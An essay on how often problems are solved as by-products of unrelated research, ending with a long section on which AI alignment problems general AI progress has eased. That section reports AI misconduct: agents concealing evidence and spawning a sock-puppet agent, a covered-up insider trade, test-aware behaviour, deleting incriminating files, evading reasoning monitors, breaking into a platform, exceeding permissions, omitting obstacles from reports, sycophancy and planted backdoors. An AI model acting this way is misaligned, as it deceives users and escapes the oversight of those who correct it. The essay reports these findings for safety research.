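DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had been trying to predict the shape from the chain since the 1960s. From 1994 they held a contest every two years in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in this contest, close to the accuracy of an experiment. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

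AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system for predicting protein structures, drew on earlier work in machine learning and biology. Researchers at Google had popularised one of its main components, a way for a neural network to calculate how relevant the parts of its input are to each other, in a 2017 system for translating languages. Biologists had spent half a century depositing protein structures in a public database, which held about 170,000 by 2020. Other researchers had noticed that when two parts of a protein touch, mutations in one often accompany mutations in the other, so comparing the protein across related species gives clues about its shape.

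AlphaFold was clearly a directed project. A DeepMind team worked on the problem for about four years, came first in the 2018 protein-structure prediction contest with a less accurate version, and then largely redesigned the network around what was known about proteins. Without that work, a translation system could not have predicted a protein's structure. By 2026, at least in mathematics, a general model could sometimes replace that whole stage, reducing the directed work from years to writing a prompt.

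Whether AlphaFold succeeded also depends on how people define the problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into that shape, which many biologists had considered part of the same problem.

### Did the answers come from where experts would have looked?

The record is mixed on Polanyi's claim that nobody can predict which research will turn out useful. Hamilton's technique was a leading approach to the Poincaré conjecture well before Perelman used it. Mathematicians had also hoped for decades to transfer Weil's result to the original Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey written before the proof, describes Weil's analogy between the two settings. A committee could have backed both approaches, but it would have had to fund the second for a very long time.

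Expert advice would have been a worse guide to the others. The solution to Kadison–Singer required ideas from computer scientists who were simplifying networks. Most specialists believed that the unit distance conjecture was true, so a funder who took their advice would have paid people to prove it. Within weeks of the model disproving it, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Their work was aimed at that conjecture from the start, but it could begin only because of the model's unexpected result.

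A committee choosing how to spend money on the Millennium problems in 2000 would hardly have considered software that learns from text. Even in 2026, forecasters did not expect a solution so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050, and that a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the Navier–Stokes effort, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (*OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, The Pioneer, 2026). P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was on the same list of targets that September and was still open in early December.

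## What rate is left after correcting for biased counting?

The famous solutions are too few to estimate a rate from. Larger counts give rates from 0.3% to 70%, but each is a percentage of something different.

| Rate | Unit | Denominator | Time window | What "unrelated" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Research step | 710 steps behind 20 weapons (Project Hindsight) | Mostly 1945 to 1963 | Science with no practical need in mind |
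| 11% | Patent | 9,017 European patents (PatVal) | The project behind each patent | The inventor called it an unexpected by-product |
| 13% | Paper | 1.25 million pairings of an NIH grant with a paper | Up to 11 years from the start of the grant | The paper shared no subject category with the grant |
| 35% | Drug | 26 drugs or drug classes that transformed medicine | Each drug's whole history | Developers first aimed it at another condition |
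| 41% | Article | 529 key articles behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed starting date | The author mentioned no interest in a disease |
| About 50% | Patent | Extra patents that followed extra NIH money | The years after the money arrived | The patent belonged to a different disease area |
| 70% | Research step | Steps behind five innovations (TRACES) | No fixed limit; back to 1895 in one case | Research without special regard for its use |
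| 70% | Paper | The same 1.25 million pairings | Up to 11 years from the start of the grant | The paper had at least one category that the grant lacked |

Only the 11% and the 35% are shares of finished inventions, so the other figures are weak evidence of how often problems are solved as by-products. The 0.3%, the 41% and the TRACES figure measure where ingredients came from, and the NIH figures measure spillovers. The rates within each group are also biased, and not all in the same direction.

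### Problems that never enter the count

The weapons, patents, drugs and medical advances in the table all worked. Hindsight's final report, from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, acknowledges that studying only research somebody had used risked "some potentially significant errors of omission".

The bias from counting only solved problems matters most to someone deciding whether to wait for a by-product solution. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, and after 20 years people have solved ten of them, two through work aimed elsewhere. A historian who studied only those ten would report a by-product rate of 20%. But someone who picked one of the 100 at random at the start and waited would have had a 2% chance of a by-product solution, a tenth of the reported rate.

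The effect of the missing problems on the 20% itself is harder to determine. Some, like the HIV vaccine, have had decades of directed work, while others have had none. None of them has been solved, so they add nothing to the count of solutions.

A list of successes also leaves out lucky findings that nobody followed up, which makes luck look rarer than it is. Yaqub describes a student named Scott, whose master's dissertation reported that a secretion from the pancreas controlled the body's use of sugar. Scott's supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before publication, but years later wrote to Scott accepting much of the blame.

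### Stories and memories

Accidents also make better stories than plans, which pushes the rate up. Yaqub started from Merton's files, and Merton knew that many of the anecdotes in them were exaggerated or legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them but mostly couldn't confirm that they were true. One correspondent sent him a piece from an airline magazine and admitted not knowing what was serendipitous about it.

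Comroe and Dripps recognised the problem in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, a 1974 article about the plan for their medical study. They told six good stories about undirected research, then wrote that such stories shouldn't be the basis of a national science policy. In one of them, a butterfly breeder named Clarke studies wing colours, which leads to the discovery of the Rh factor in human blood. That story is exaggerated. Other researchers had found the Rh factor by 1940, and Clarke's later work helped to prevent the disease it can cause in newborn babies.

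Comroe and Dripps improved on earlier studies by asking doctors to choose the medical advances, to avoid picking examples that suited them. But they and their consultants still chose the research behind each advance, and they admitted to a strong conviction about what they would find.

A count based on anecdotes will find too much luck, but one based on scientific papers will tend to find too little. Researchers usually leave out dead ends and present their work as a logical sequence. Yaqub notes that the physicist Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe how his ideas had actually developed, because journals gave him no place to do it. Some scientists also worry that admitting to luck will make them look less competent.

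Even inventors who try to be accurate may misremember what they expected once they know how a project ended. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on how people judge history, warns that both lay people and professionals exaggerate how predictable events were. Yaqub compares scientists who claim to have had a hunch to a lottery winner who says she knew all along that she would win. Such errors in inventors' memories would move some inventions from "unexpected by-product" to "expected by-product" or "target", and make the 11% too low.

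The PatVal answers suggest that inventors' accounts of their aims are unreliable in other ways too. The survey's *Annex II. Survey Results* also reports why people stopped developing their inventions. In Germany, 57% said that the invention had met its original aims, although only 28% had called it the target of a research project. In France, only 24% said that it had met its original aims, although 44% had called it the target of a project. These differences strengthen the suspicion that inventors in different countries understood the questions differently. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an invention can have an aim without a project, and people can stop for other reasons, such as the patent race that 70% mentioned in France.

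Applicants also write grant summaries to win money, so they may have planned some of the NIH-funded papers that seem off-topic. Yaqub expects this to produce overestimates of unplanned results, and it could affect both the 70% and the 13%.

### Long windows and narrow categories

Tracing a solution's history further back brings in more undirected research. For example, Comroe and Dripps listed 25 bodies of knowledge that surgeons needed for open-heart surgery, and the history of just one, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, goes back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

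Another item on the list is the machine that pumps and oxygenates blood during heart surgery. The surgeon John Gibbon spent about 15 years on directed research to build one. Comroe and Dripps asked what people had to learn before Gibbon could even think of such a machine. They pointed out that he started in 1934, the year pure heparin, which keeps blood from clotting, became available. Physiologists had discovered heparin while studying how blood clots.

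Gibbon set out to build the heart-lung machine, so it was not a by-product of unrelated research, even though his work is a small part of the very long list of work that made it possible. Looking further back in time therefore raises the share of contributing work that wasn't aimed at the machine, without showing that anyone solved the problem by accident.

Hindsight's short window had the opposite effect. The study compared weapons with similar ones from 10 to 20 years earlier, and only 10% of the innovations it counted had existed when the older weapon was designed. We should expect roughly that share from a method designed to find what is new.

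The time window also affects grant studies, though less. Aslan and colleagues found that each additional year between the start of a grant and a paper raised the paper's chance of having an unexpected category by about 0.9 percentage points. A paper published ten years into a grant would therefore be about 8 percentage points more likely to have one than a paper from the second year.

The choice of categories matters more. The share of NIH papers counted as off topic would be zero with a single category called "medicine" and nearly 100% with a separate category for every gene. Merging similar categories lowered the NIH figure from 70% to 58%, and a coarser grouping would have lowered it further.

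The number of categories on the grant has a similar effect. In the same study, each extra category made a paper about 1.7 points less likely to have an unexpected category. Other things being equal, papers from a grant with ten categories would be about 14 points less likely to have one than papers from a grant with two. Some of that difference may reflect real differences between grants, but a longer list of expected subjects also leaves fewer subjects that could count as unexpected.

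### The missing correction is effort

Even if the by-product rate were measured perfectly, a funder couldn't use it alone to decide whether to pay for directed work, because the rate depends on how much directed and unrelated research people did. For example, if nobody works on a problem directly, any solution to it will be a by-product.

To correct for this, let D be the amount of effort that people put into solving a particular problem, and let R be all other research. Suppose each unit of directed effort solves the problem at an average rate *a*, and each unit of other research solves it at an average rate *b*. Directed work then produces solutions at a rate of *a*D and other research produces them at *b*R, so:

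by-product share = *b*R / (*a*D + *b*R)

If we know the share, which we can call *s*, and the ratio of R to D, we can rearrange this to compare the two kinds of work:

*a*/*b* = (R/D) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

Suppose the by-product share is 20% and there is 99 times as much other research as directed research. Then *a*/*b* is 99 × 0.8/0.2, or 396, so a unit of directed effort is 396 times as productive for that problem as an average unit of other research. These inputs are illustrative, though 20% is close to the share of unexpected by-products among PatVal's project inventions. Nobody has measured D and R for a large set of problems.

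By-products can supply a fifth of the solutions because there is so much unrelated research, even though it is hundreds of times less productive per dollar than directed work. In this example, doubling the directed effort would raise the overall rate of solutions by 80%, while adding the same amount of money to everything else would raise it by about 0.2%.

The share is also a poor measure of how useful unrelated research is. If directed effort in the example fell by 90%, the by-product share would rise from 20% to about 71%, even though unrelated research would be no more likely to solve the problem. A high by-product share could therefore mean that a field's problems are unusually likely to be solved by luck, or just that hardly anyone has been working on them directly.

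The figure of 396 exaggerates the advantage of directed effort over a sensible alternative, because it uses all other research as the comparison, and nobody who wants a battery would fund a random sample of that. If all the by-product solutions come from the tenth of other research closest to the problem, directed effort is about 40 times as productive as that tenth. If they all come from the closest hundredth, and a funder can tell in advance which hundredth that is, the advantage falls to about four times.

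The model also treats *a* as fixed, when it depends on what other people have already discovered. Gibbon would have failed in 1834 because the discoveries he needed hadn't been made. If everyone moved to directed work, they would eventually run short of discoveries to use, and *a* would fall. Each person added to a problem may also contribute less than the last. The calculation can therefore help decide where to spend a little more money, but not how a country should divide its whole research budget.

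### How long a by-product takes

A funder with a deadline also needs to know how quickly solutions arrive. Suppose unrelated research solves a problem at a constant rate of 2% a year. The chance that it does so within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*), which is about 10% in five years, 33% in 20 and 63% in 50.

If by-products make up 20% of solutions, as in the earlier example, directed work must solve the problem at a rate of 8% a year, which brings the combined rate to 10%. The chance of a solution is then about 39% within five years and over 99% within 50. Without paying for directed work, someone who can wait 50 years may still do reasonably well, but someone who needs the answer in five loses about three quarters of their chance.

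The 2% is again only illustrative, and the constant rate is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. If half the problems have a by-product rate of 4% and nobody will ever solve the rest by accident, the average starts at 2%, but the chance over 50 years is only 43%, because the easier problems get solved early. The rate can also jump when somebody invents a powerful new tool. An estimate of how often famous conjectures are solved, based on the record up to 2025, would have been far too low for 2026.

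### Stanley and Lehman's case against objectives

The argument so far is that a unit of directed work does much more for its own problem than a unit of unrelated work. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the reverse can be true for ambitious goals, because the steps towards a distant goal often look nothing like it. Someone who keeps only the steps that seem to bring the goal closer will therefore throw away the ones that matter. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who first experimented with such tubes weren't trying to compute anything, so a nineteenth-century planner who wanted a computer would have had no reason to fund them.

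Lehman and Stanley's best-known evidence is an experiment with simulated robots in a maze, described in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A program bred small neural networks to steer the robots, selecting some networks in each round and randomly changing them to produce the next. The goal-seeking version favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The other version, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished.

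In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends were close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before reaching it. Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials. Goal-seeking search solved the maze in three of 40 runs and novelty search in 39 of 40. Choosing the robots at random worked in four of 40, so goal-seeking search did no better than random selection.

This result shows that having a goal can be worse than having none if people measure progress towards it badly. The Virus Cancer Program looks a bit like the goal-seeking robots, since its managers kept working towards a vaccine for a virus that didn't exist. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result applies to most research.

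One reason comes from the same paper, in which Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs, and goal-seeking search in two. A robot that keeps reaching new places must eventually find the exit if the maze is enclosed, but without the wall there are endless new places and hardly any of them are useful. Research seems much more like the maze with the missing wall, because there will always be new things to measure.

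The goal-seeking robots were also a weak comparison for directed research. The program selected them by straight-line distance to the exit and kept using that measure even when many of them ended up against the same wall. A human team can notice that it is stuck, back up and look for a better way to measure progress, and a funder can pay several teams to try different routes. The experiment also favoured novelty search. The experimenters defined novelty by where a robot finished, which is what matters in a maze, and they knew where the exit was, so they could recognise a solution when a robot found one. A researcher following curiosity may not recognise a solution to someone else's problem.

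The effort model gives a rough test. If directed and other research were equally productive per unit of effort, by-products would make up 99% of solutions if there were 99 times as much other research, and 90% if there were only nine times as much. If other research were more productive, as in the maze, the share would be even higher. None of the surveys of inventors or studies of drugs found a share close to 90%.

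Stanley and Lehman have a fair reply. They accept that objectives work for modest goals, and most patents are modest. They may have in mind goals that nobody has reached yet, which these studies leave out. Most other research also has objectives of its own, so comparing it with directed research doesn't quite test novelty search. And, as with the Kadison–Singer problem, the last step can look directed even if the crucial idea came from elsewhere. Their argument therefore remains plausible for problems where nobody knows what progress would look like, but it is a weak general case against working on the problem you want to solve.

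### What range is defensible for each claim?

Nearly every hard solution probably used at least one ingredient from work on another problem or on no particular problem. This is the safest claim, and it is difficult to think of an exception. The share of ingredients that came from undirected research is much less certain. Studies that look back over long periods put it between about 37% and 70%. For the last 10 or 20 years before a solution, it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half, depending mostly on the kind of innovation and on who classifies the ingredients.

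For spillovers, roughly one NIH-funded paper in ten is wholly off topic, and between half and two thirds are at least partly off topic after allowing for classification errors and overlapping categories. About half of the extra patents are in another disease area, though the margin of error is wide. These figures come from American medical research and could be quite different in a field with fewer shared methods.

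The rate of by-product solutions is the hardest to estimate. Unexpected by-products made up about 5% of inventions from research projects in Japan, 16% in the United States, and 19% in Europe (26% in Germany). Estimates from drug studies range from about 6%, which is probably too low, to 35%, which includes deliberate searches for new uses. A defensible range for practical problems that people have solved is therefore about 5% to 35%, and 10% to 20% seems most likely. This is a judgement rather than a statistical confidence interval, because the biases don't cancel in any known way.

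That range may not hold for the hardest problems, and the three solved Millennium problems are too few to settle the question.

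## Which alignment problems has general AI research eased?

The rates so far come from solved problems. AI alignment is still open, but parts of it may have become easier. General AI research is an obvious source of help, because companies spend far more on making AI systems capable than anyone spends on aligning them. If by-products are common, this research should have produced a few that help with alignment by now, and it has produced at least one.

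### Learning what people value

For most of the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward based on how well it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why this approach made alignment look so hard. A program can learn to win at Go without learning anything about people, and nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. In 2019, leading AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone would ever work out how to do so.

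Writing the values into the reward looked hopeless, because anything the designers left out could go badly wrong. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard argument that if a system can affect *n* things but its reward depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extremes. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to slow down for pedestrians, and a designer who accounts for pedestrians may still forget dogs.

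Then companies began training language models on vast amounts of human writing. They wanted systems that could write and answer questions, and predicting text turned out to be a good way to build them. People's writing is full of complaints, apologies, advice and arguments about who behaved badly, so a system that predicts it well has to learn a great deal about what people want and object to, without anyone having to list those things.

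If the problem was getting human values into a machine in a usable form, general AI research more or less solved it as a by-product. Alignment researchers now depend on that result. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document of written principles, which would be useless if the models couldn't already interpret a word like "harmless" at least roughly.

An early blog post, *Alignment By Default*, asked whether a powerful system that learned from unlabelled data would also learn human values along the way. It considered this a plausible route to aligned AI without special effort, but put the chance of success at only about 10%, because learning what people value is just part of the problem.

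### Does a system that understands values act on them?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks the remaining alignment problems are turning out to be easy too. He gives his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, though he says he isn't fully convinced. According to Transformer, he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

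Garriga-Alonso finds it very difficult to make current models dishonest just by giving them instructions. In one well-known test, a model playing a stock trader under pressure made an illegal trade on inside information and then covered it up. He thinks the model had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted this. The rate of such trades fell to nearly zero when the testers' instructions strongly discouraged them and rose to nearly 100% when the instructions encouraged them.

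He also points out that simple fixes have worked better than pessimists expected. When Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a model against a lie detector based on its internal activity, the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, though one might have expected the model to learn to fool the detector. He argues that if today's models are well aligned, people can use each model to help align the next.

The usual reply is that a model can understand values without acting on them. The stock-trading test can support either side. It is encouraging that the model followed the rule once somebody spelled it out, but it presumably already knew that insider trading was illegal. Designers can't spell out every rule in advance, which was the original difficulty with rewards.

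A system can also use its understanding of people against them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code.

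The phrase "by default" is also a problem, because the well-behaved models that impress Garriga-Alonso went through a lot of training meant to make them behave well, and safety researchers developed much of it. He still wants people to do "all the obvious things for alignment". Even if he is right that current tools will suffice, many of them came from directed research, so their success would be weak evidence of what happens when nobody works on the problem.

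### Reasoning that people can read

Written reasoning is probably the second-best case of a by-product. Language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering, and companies trained them to do this at length mainly because it improved their mathematics and programming. It also gave overseers written reasoning to check. A language model will sometimes write in plain English that it is about to cheat on a test, whereas AlphaGo Zero's reasons for a move are encoded in millions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

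Garriga-Alonso relies on this too. He accepts that current models may be too weak to take over the world. But he argues that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning unless someone trains them to, and nobody had seen such a plot there.

But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acts as it does. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report on a 2025 model, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the model's internal activity and it deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. The change may just have damaged the model's thinking. Anthropic expected monitoring of reasoning to be quite valuable, but said it had no good method for deciding how far to trust that monitoring. Some sabotage also needs very little thought, since an AI system that wanted to spoil a safety experiment might only have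 to flip a minus sign.

This help could disappear. Companies kept written reasoning because it made models perform better, so they will have a strong incentive to switch if they find a better-performing method that people can't read. People who care about oversight would then have to argue for keeping the readable version and perhaps accept its lower performance.

### Do safety scores rise with capability?

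In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety improves along with capability. They worried about "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score. They collected each model's results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, put the results on the same scale, and found the single direction along which the models differed most. That direction captured about 71% of the variation in the results, and each model's position along it was its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical ones. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer.

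| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what people consider moral | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups alike when making decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting tricks for getting harmful answers | Three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
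| Avoiding harm, power-seeking and rule-breaking in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −46% to −53% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

The top and bottom of this table fit the claim that understanding differs from acting. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more and behaved worse in the text adventures. Ren and colleagues were wary of relying on that distinction, and found that intuition was generally a poor guide to which test scores would rise with capability.

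Scores on about half of the safety tests rose strongly with capability, but this doesn't mean that general AI research had solved half of alignment. Two of the tests that researchers used to study oversight of superhuman systems were just difficult exams, so more capable models scored higher on them whether or not anyone could oversee those models. And some of the tests on which scores fell, such as the one on weapons, concern misuse by people more than alignment.

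The correlations also don't isolate the effect of capability, because a company that builds a better model may also give it more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating some tests on models without chat training. The correlation for sycophancy was nearly the same, at −66%, so chat training alone probably doesn't explain it. All of these models were far weaker than today's.

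### What later studies found

Newer results on sycophancy are more encouraging and show that larger models aren't always more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared large and small versions of Google's Gemini models. In the 2.5 generation, the larger model was more sycophantic, scoring 1.94 against the smaller model's 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, both sizes improved, and the larger model was slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. Something in Google's training may have changed between the generations, but the study couldn't confirm this.

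The evidence on honesty is more encouraging. *DeepSight* (2026) found that openly available models with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones on three honesty tests, by 13, 10 and 7 points. The 7-point gain was on the test from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy because a model can score well on many "honesty" tests just by knowing more. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from knowledge.

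Other studies found hardly any relationship. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When the group was expanded to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, which is close to zero, though the change could be due to chance. Similarly capable models from different developers also behaved quite differently, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

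*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's everyday lives, found a similar pattern among models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model, scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

It may be more useful to ask how much work it takes to correct a failure as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, assumes that this effort follows the formula

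*B* = *aN*^α

where *N* is the size of the model and α differs from one failure to another. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so alignment takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with size. If α is above 1, it takes a growing share.

Canale measured how the amount of correction needed changes with model size, using open models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, the scaling exponent α was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed roughly 10% less correction. For risky attitudes that the models expressed, α was 0.48, so the larger model needed about three times as much. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, or nearly eight times as much, but it was too uncertain to say whether the true value was above or below 1.

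The researchers also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. When the trigger was known, a few hundred examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When training didn't use the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes. This is roughly what one would expect if scale helps mainly with failures that people can see, though Canale makes no claim about the strongest commercial models.

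### Models that recognise tests

All of these scores are a reliable guide only if models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, and results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on that. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented situations that each offered a chance to misbehave, such as deleting evidence just before an audit. It misbehaved in none of them, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

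Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't notice that it was in a test or a story. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that seemed to represent this idea. One method was to record the activity when the model read that a scenario was fictional, record it again when the model read that the scenario was real, and subtract one from the other. They then pushed the model's activity away from those patterns while it worked.

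The model mentioned tests much less often, and it started to misbehave when some patterns were suppressed. Most patterns led to misbehaviour rates between zero and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Pushing the activity in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour is unknown, although people often quote the 8% as if it were that rate. The figure could be too low because suppression was only partial. It could also be too high, because it is the highest of several results and the patterns may have mixed up the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well. In tests about sabotaging research, the same method raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In tests about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

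Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems better behaved than its predecessor, but by less than the original scores suggested. Anthropic thinks that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its principles, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Even if that's right, the score is no more informative about how the model behaves outside tests. Anthropic didn't publish full results from one group of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

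Noticing that a situation is contrived depends partly on general ability, so general AI research has probably made this part of alignment harder. Christiano said in November 2026 that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

OpenAI's recent results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In July 2026, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the rate of such violations fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had a strong reason to fix this failure, and a score of zero is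 less reassuring after Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2026 OpenAI released newer models, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at professional work. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions with a targeted fix, adding instructions to its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

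The newer models did not do better on every test, as they should have if alignment came along with capability. But this is only one small step between versions, and a model can't improve on a test where the previous one already scored close to perfect. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a small step in the other direction, calling the model's alignment risk "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

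### Human feedback came from safety research

Alignment research has also helped general AI research. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano helped invent it while working on alignment at OpenAI, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, so the method partly addressed the problem of leaving things out of the reward.

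The same method made language models much easier to use. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. OpenAI used human feedback to train its models to follow instructions. Its release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the method central to a large industry.

At first it seemed that training models with human feedback might make them less capable. Canale's review of earlier work notes that it lowered the scores of OpenAI's models on some language tests, until researchers changed the training to avoid most of the loss. Another study found that the method made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved larger ones. After that, companies had commercial reasons to use it, whatever they thought about safety.

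This is a spillover from directed research, much like those from the NIH's disease grants. It also makes by-products harder to count. When a company uses human feedback to improve a chatbot it sells, the work looks like general AI research, but part of the idea came from people working on alignment. If the chatbot also turns out to be better aligned, those people deserve some of the credit.

Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have described human feedback, Christiano's own method, as a temporary "band-aid", according to Field, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and not for helping. A system can raise its score by flattering the person who rates it. Studies in Canale's review link sycophancy to the preferences people express in their ratings, so the method may have eased one alignment problem and made another worse.

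Automatic scoring has the same weakness. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face break-in. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

### Systems that surpass their overseers

Human ratings also depend on people being able to tell good work from bad. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability, although he says basic ways of using AI to help with oversight have worked better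 than he expected.

They said this before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A computer could check that proof, but many tasks people give AI have no such check. If a model writes a million lines of ordinary software, or recommends a policy whose effects will take years to appear, people may not be able to tell whether it did what they wanted.

General AI research could make oversight easier or harder, because it improves both the overseer's tools and the system being overseen. Canale cites one study in which oversight worked less well as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew. Another study found that undetected deception fell from 34% in a small model to 14% in a very large one when researchers trained them with a very accurate lie detector. That result held only if the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

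Garriga-Alonso proposes keeping the gap small by having each model help align the next one. How well this works depends on whether people can still spot failures. If each handover works 95% of the time and nobody notices the failures, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99%, it is about 82%. The odds are much better if people notice most failures and retrain the model, which they have often been able to do so far. But a model could become good enough to hide a failure before anyone has learned to prevent it.

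Experts with much the same evidence disagree widely about the risk from AI. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, partly because current models are better aligned than he had anticipated. In November, Christiano said that if development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Both estimates are judgements, and the two men weren't estimating quite the same thing. Good behaviour in today's models is only weak evidence about systems that people can no longer check.

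### Could AI do the alignment research itself?

Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel. He says the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. If a model built for general purposes did this, funding for general AI research would have paid for most of the work, as it did for many of the mathematical results of 2026.

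AI already does some of the work of alignment testing. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had one model invent situations, test another model in them and flag worrying behaviour. This let the company run far more tests than people could have written by hand, but some of the invented situations were clumsy enough to reveal that they were tests.

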